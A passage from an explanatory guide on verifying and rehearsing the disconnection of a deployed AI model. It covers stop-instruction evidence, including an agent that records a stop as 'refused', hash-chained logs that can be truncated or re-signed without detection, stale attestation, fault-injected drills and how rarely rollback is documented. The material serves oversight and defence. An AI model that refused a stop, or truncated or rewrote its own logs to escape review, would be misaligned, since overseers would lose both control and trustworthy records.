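Zhu and Wang stress that checking evidence doesn't shut anything down. Somebody still has to revoke the credentials and stop the tasks. The checker can only examine what people submit, and its verdict won't cover any channel the specification omits.

It also matters who made the observation. The IETF's *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), a draft from the main standards body for internet protocols, distinguishes a record made where a stop instruction takes effect from an acknowledgement by a program that only passed the instruction along. The outcome recorded where the instruction takes effect can be "applied", "refused", "no effect" or "unknown". Even "applied" refers only to the agent, for example to a task entering a stopped state, and doesn't cover a payment the task was making. The draft is unfinished and expires in March 2027.

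A supplier can also protect the order of its records by linking them. Each record *rᵢ* gets a fingerprint that depends on the one before:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*rᵢ*, *hᵢ*₋₁)

Changing an old record changes every later fingerprint, but removing records from the end leaves a chain that still passes verification. The invented company could therefore receive a valid log that stops just before an embarrassing call. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) makes the general point that individually valid records may not form a complete log. It also concedes that an operator who controls both the database and the signing key could rewrite the history and sign it again. Anyone with an earlier export could detect the rewrite, so the company should save the latest fingerprint every day while the assistant is running.

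Evidence also gets old. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) calls evidence "expired" when it is too old to trust as current, and "contested" when it doesn't match the expected values. If the supplier restores a backup on day 100, the index can exist again even though the supplier's day-93 statement that it was deleted was accurate. Frimpong calls governance that looks strong in documents but doesn't work in practice "paper compliance". A folder of valid signatures would be an example if nobody had retried the credentials.

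### When to rehearse

The company should rehearse the disconnection once before the assistant gets access to real data, then every three months on a test account with its own grant, webhook and scheduled job. If a fault is equally likely to appear at any time, it goes unnoticed on average for half the interval between tests, or about six and a half weeks with quarterly tests and 26 weeks with annual ones. The quarterly schedule is a judgement, not an established standard, and a company whose assistant can only read a shared calendar could reasonably test less often.

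A test account doesn't cover the organization-wide grant or the shared database key, so once a year the company should disconnect the whole assistant for a day, restore a copy of the database and have staff use their fallbacks.

A disconnection test that has never failed may be unable to detect a problem. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* suggests deliberately introducing problems such as out-of-date credentials, missing evidence and duplicate requests. In one rehearsal a year, somebody could leave a webhook in place without telling the tester. If the tester reports the webhook as closed, the test needs fixing before anyone relies on its other results.

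Some changes call for a new test without waiting for the next date:

- a new channel, a broader permission or a connector that gains tools for changing data
- a new way of signing in or connecting, such as Google's planned switch to its own MCP servers
- a new outside AI service, or a change in how long the supplier keeps data
- a change in how the company saves old values
- the departure of an employee who owns a channel
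- a repair after a failed test

The company can retest only the channels that the change affects. A new model may use different tools and leave different changes to undo, but it doesn't by itself affect whether Google refuses a revoked token, so the company doesn't need to retest every credential. The report should record the version of each connector tested, so the company can tell when a result no longer applies.

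### How often developers describe rollback

Two reviews of published material give a company choosing an assistant little reason to assume that the supplier has already solved all this. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered (6%), and none of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeded or what it cost. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) found that only 2 of 63 public artifacts clearly described recovery. Another 38 described it partially, 20 were unclear, 2 lacked it, and it didn't apply to one.

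*Always-On Agents* began with 97 works, then added 147 from mainstream research on agent memory and evaluation, 171 from searches aimed at neglected subjects, including rollback, deletion and permissions, and 20 from five final rounds. The targeted searches should have made rollback look more common than it is in the wider literature, so its rarity is striking. But the 435 works also include benchmarks, surveys and older psychology papers, which wouldn't be expected to offer rollback, so the share of actual agent systems that offer it could be higher than 6%.

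Shi and DiFranzo examined 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. They favoured sources that described in detail how agents run. To count as clear, a source had to describe a way to undo, offset, pause or repair an effect outside the agent, and retrying the task didn't qualify. Both clear cases were research papers. Only 4 of the 63 sources clearly described a checker that was independent of the agent, whereas 40 clearly described the agent's tools. One person did the main coding, and Shi and DiFranzo report no independent check of those judgements. For *Always-On Agents*, a second person labelled 236 works without seeing the original labels, and agreement was 0.82 on categories such as rollback.

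Neither figure is an estimate of how many deployed products can undo their actions. Both teams chose their sources for relevance, not at random, and counted publications instead of products. A supplier may have a good recovery system it has never described publicly, and a well-documented one may fail when a customer needs it. To estimate how common working rollback is, somebody would have to take a random sample of products in use, make changes with each one and try to reverse them.
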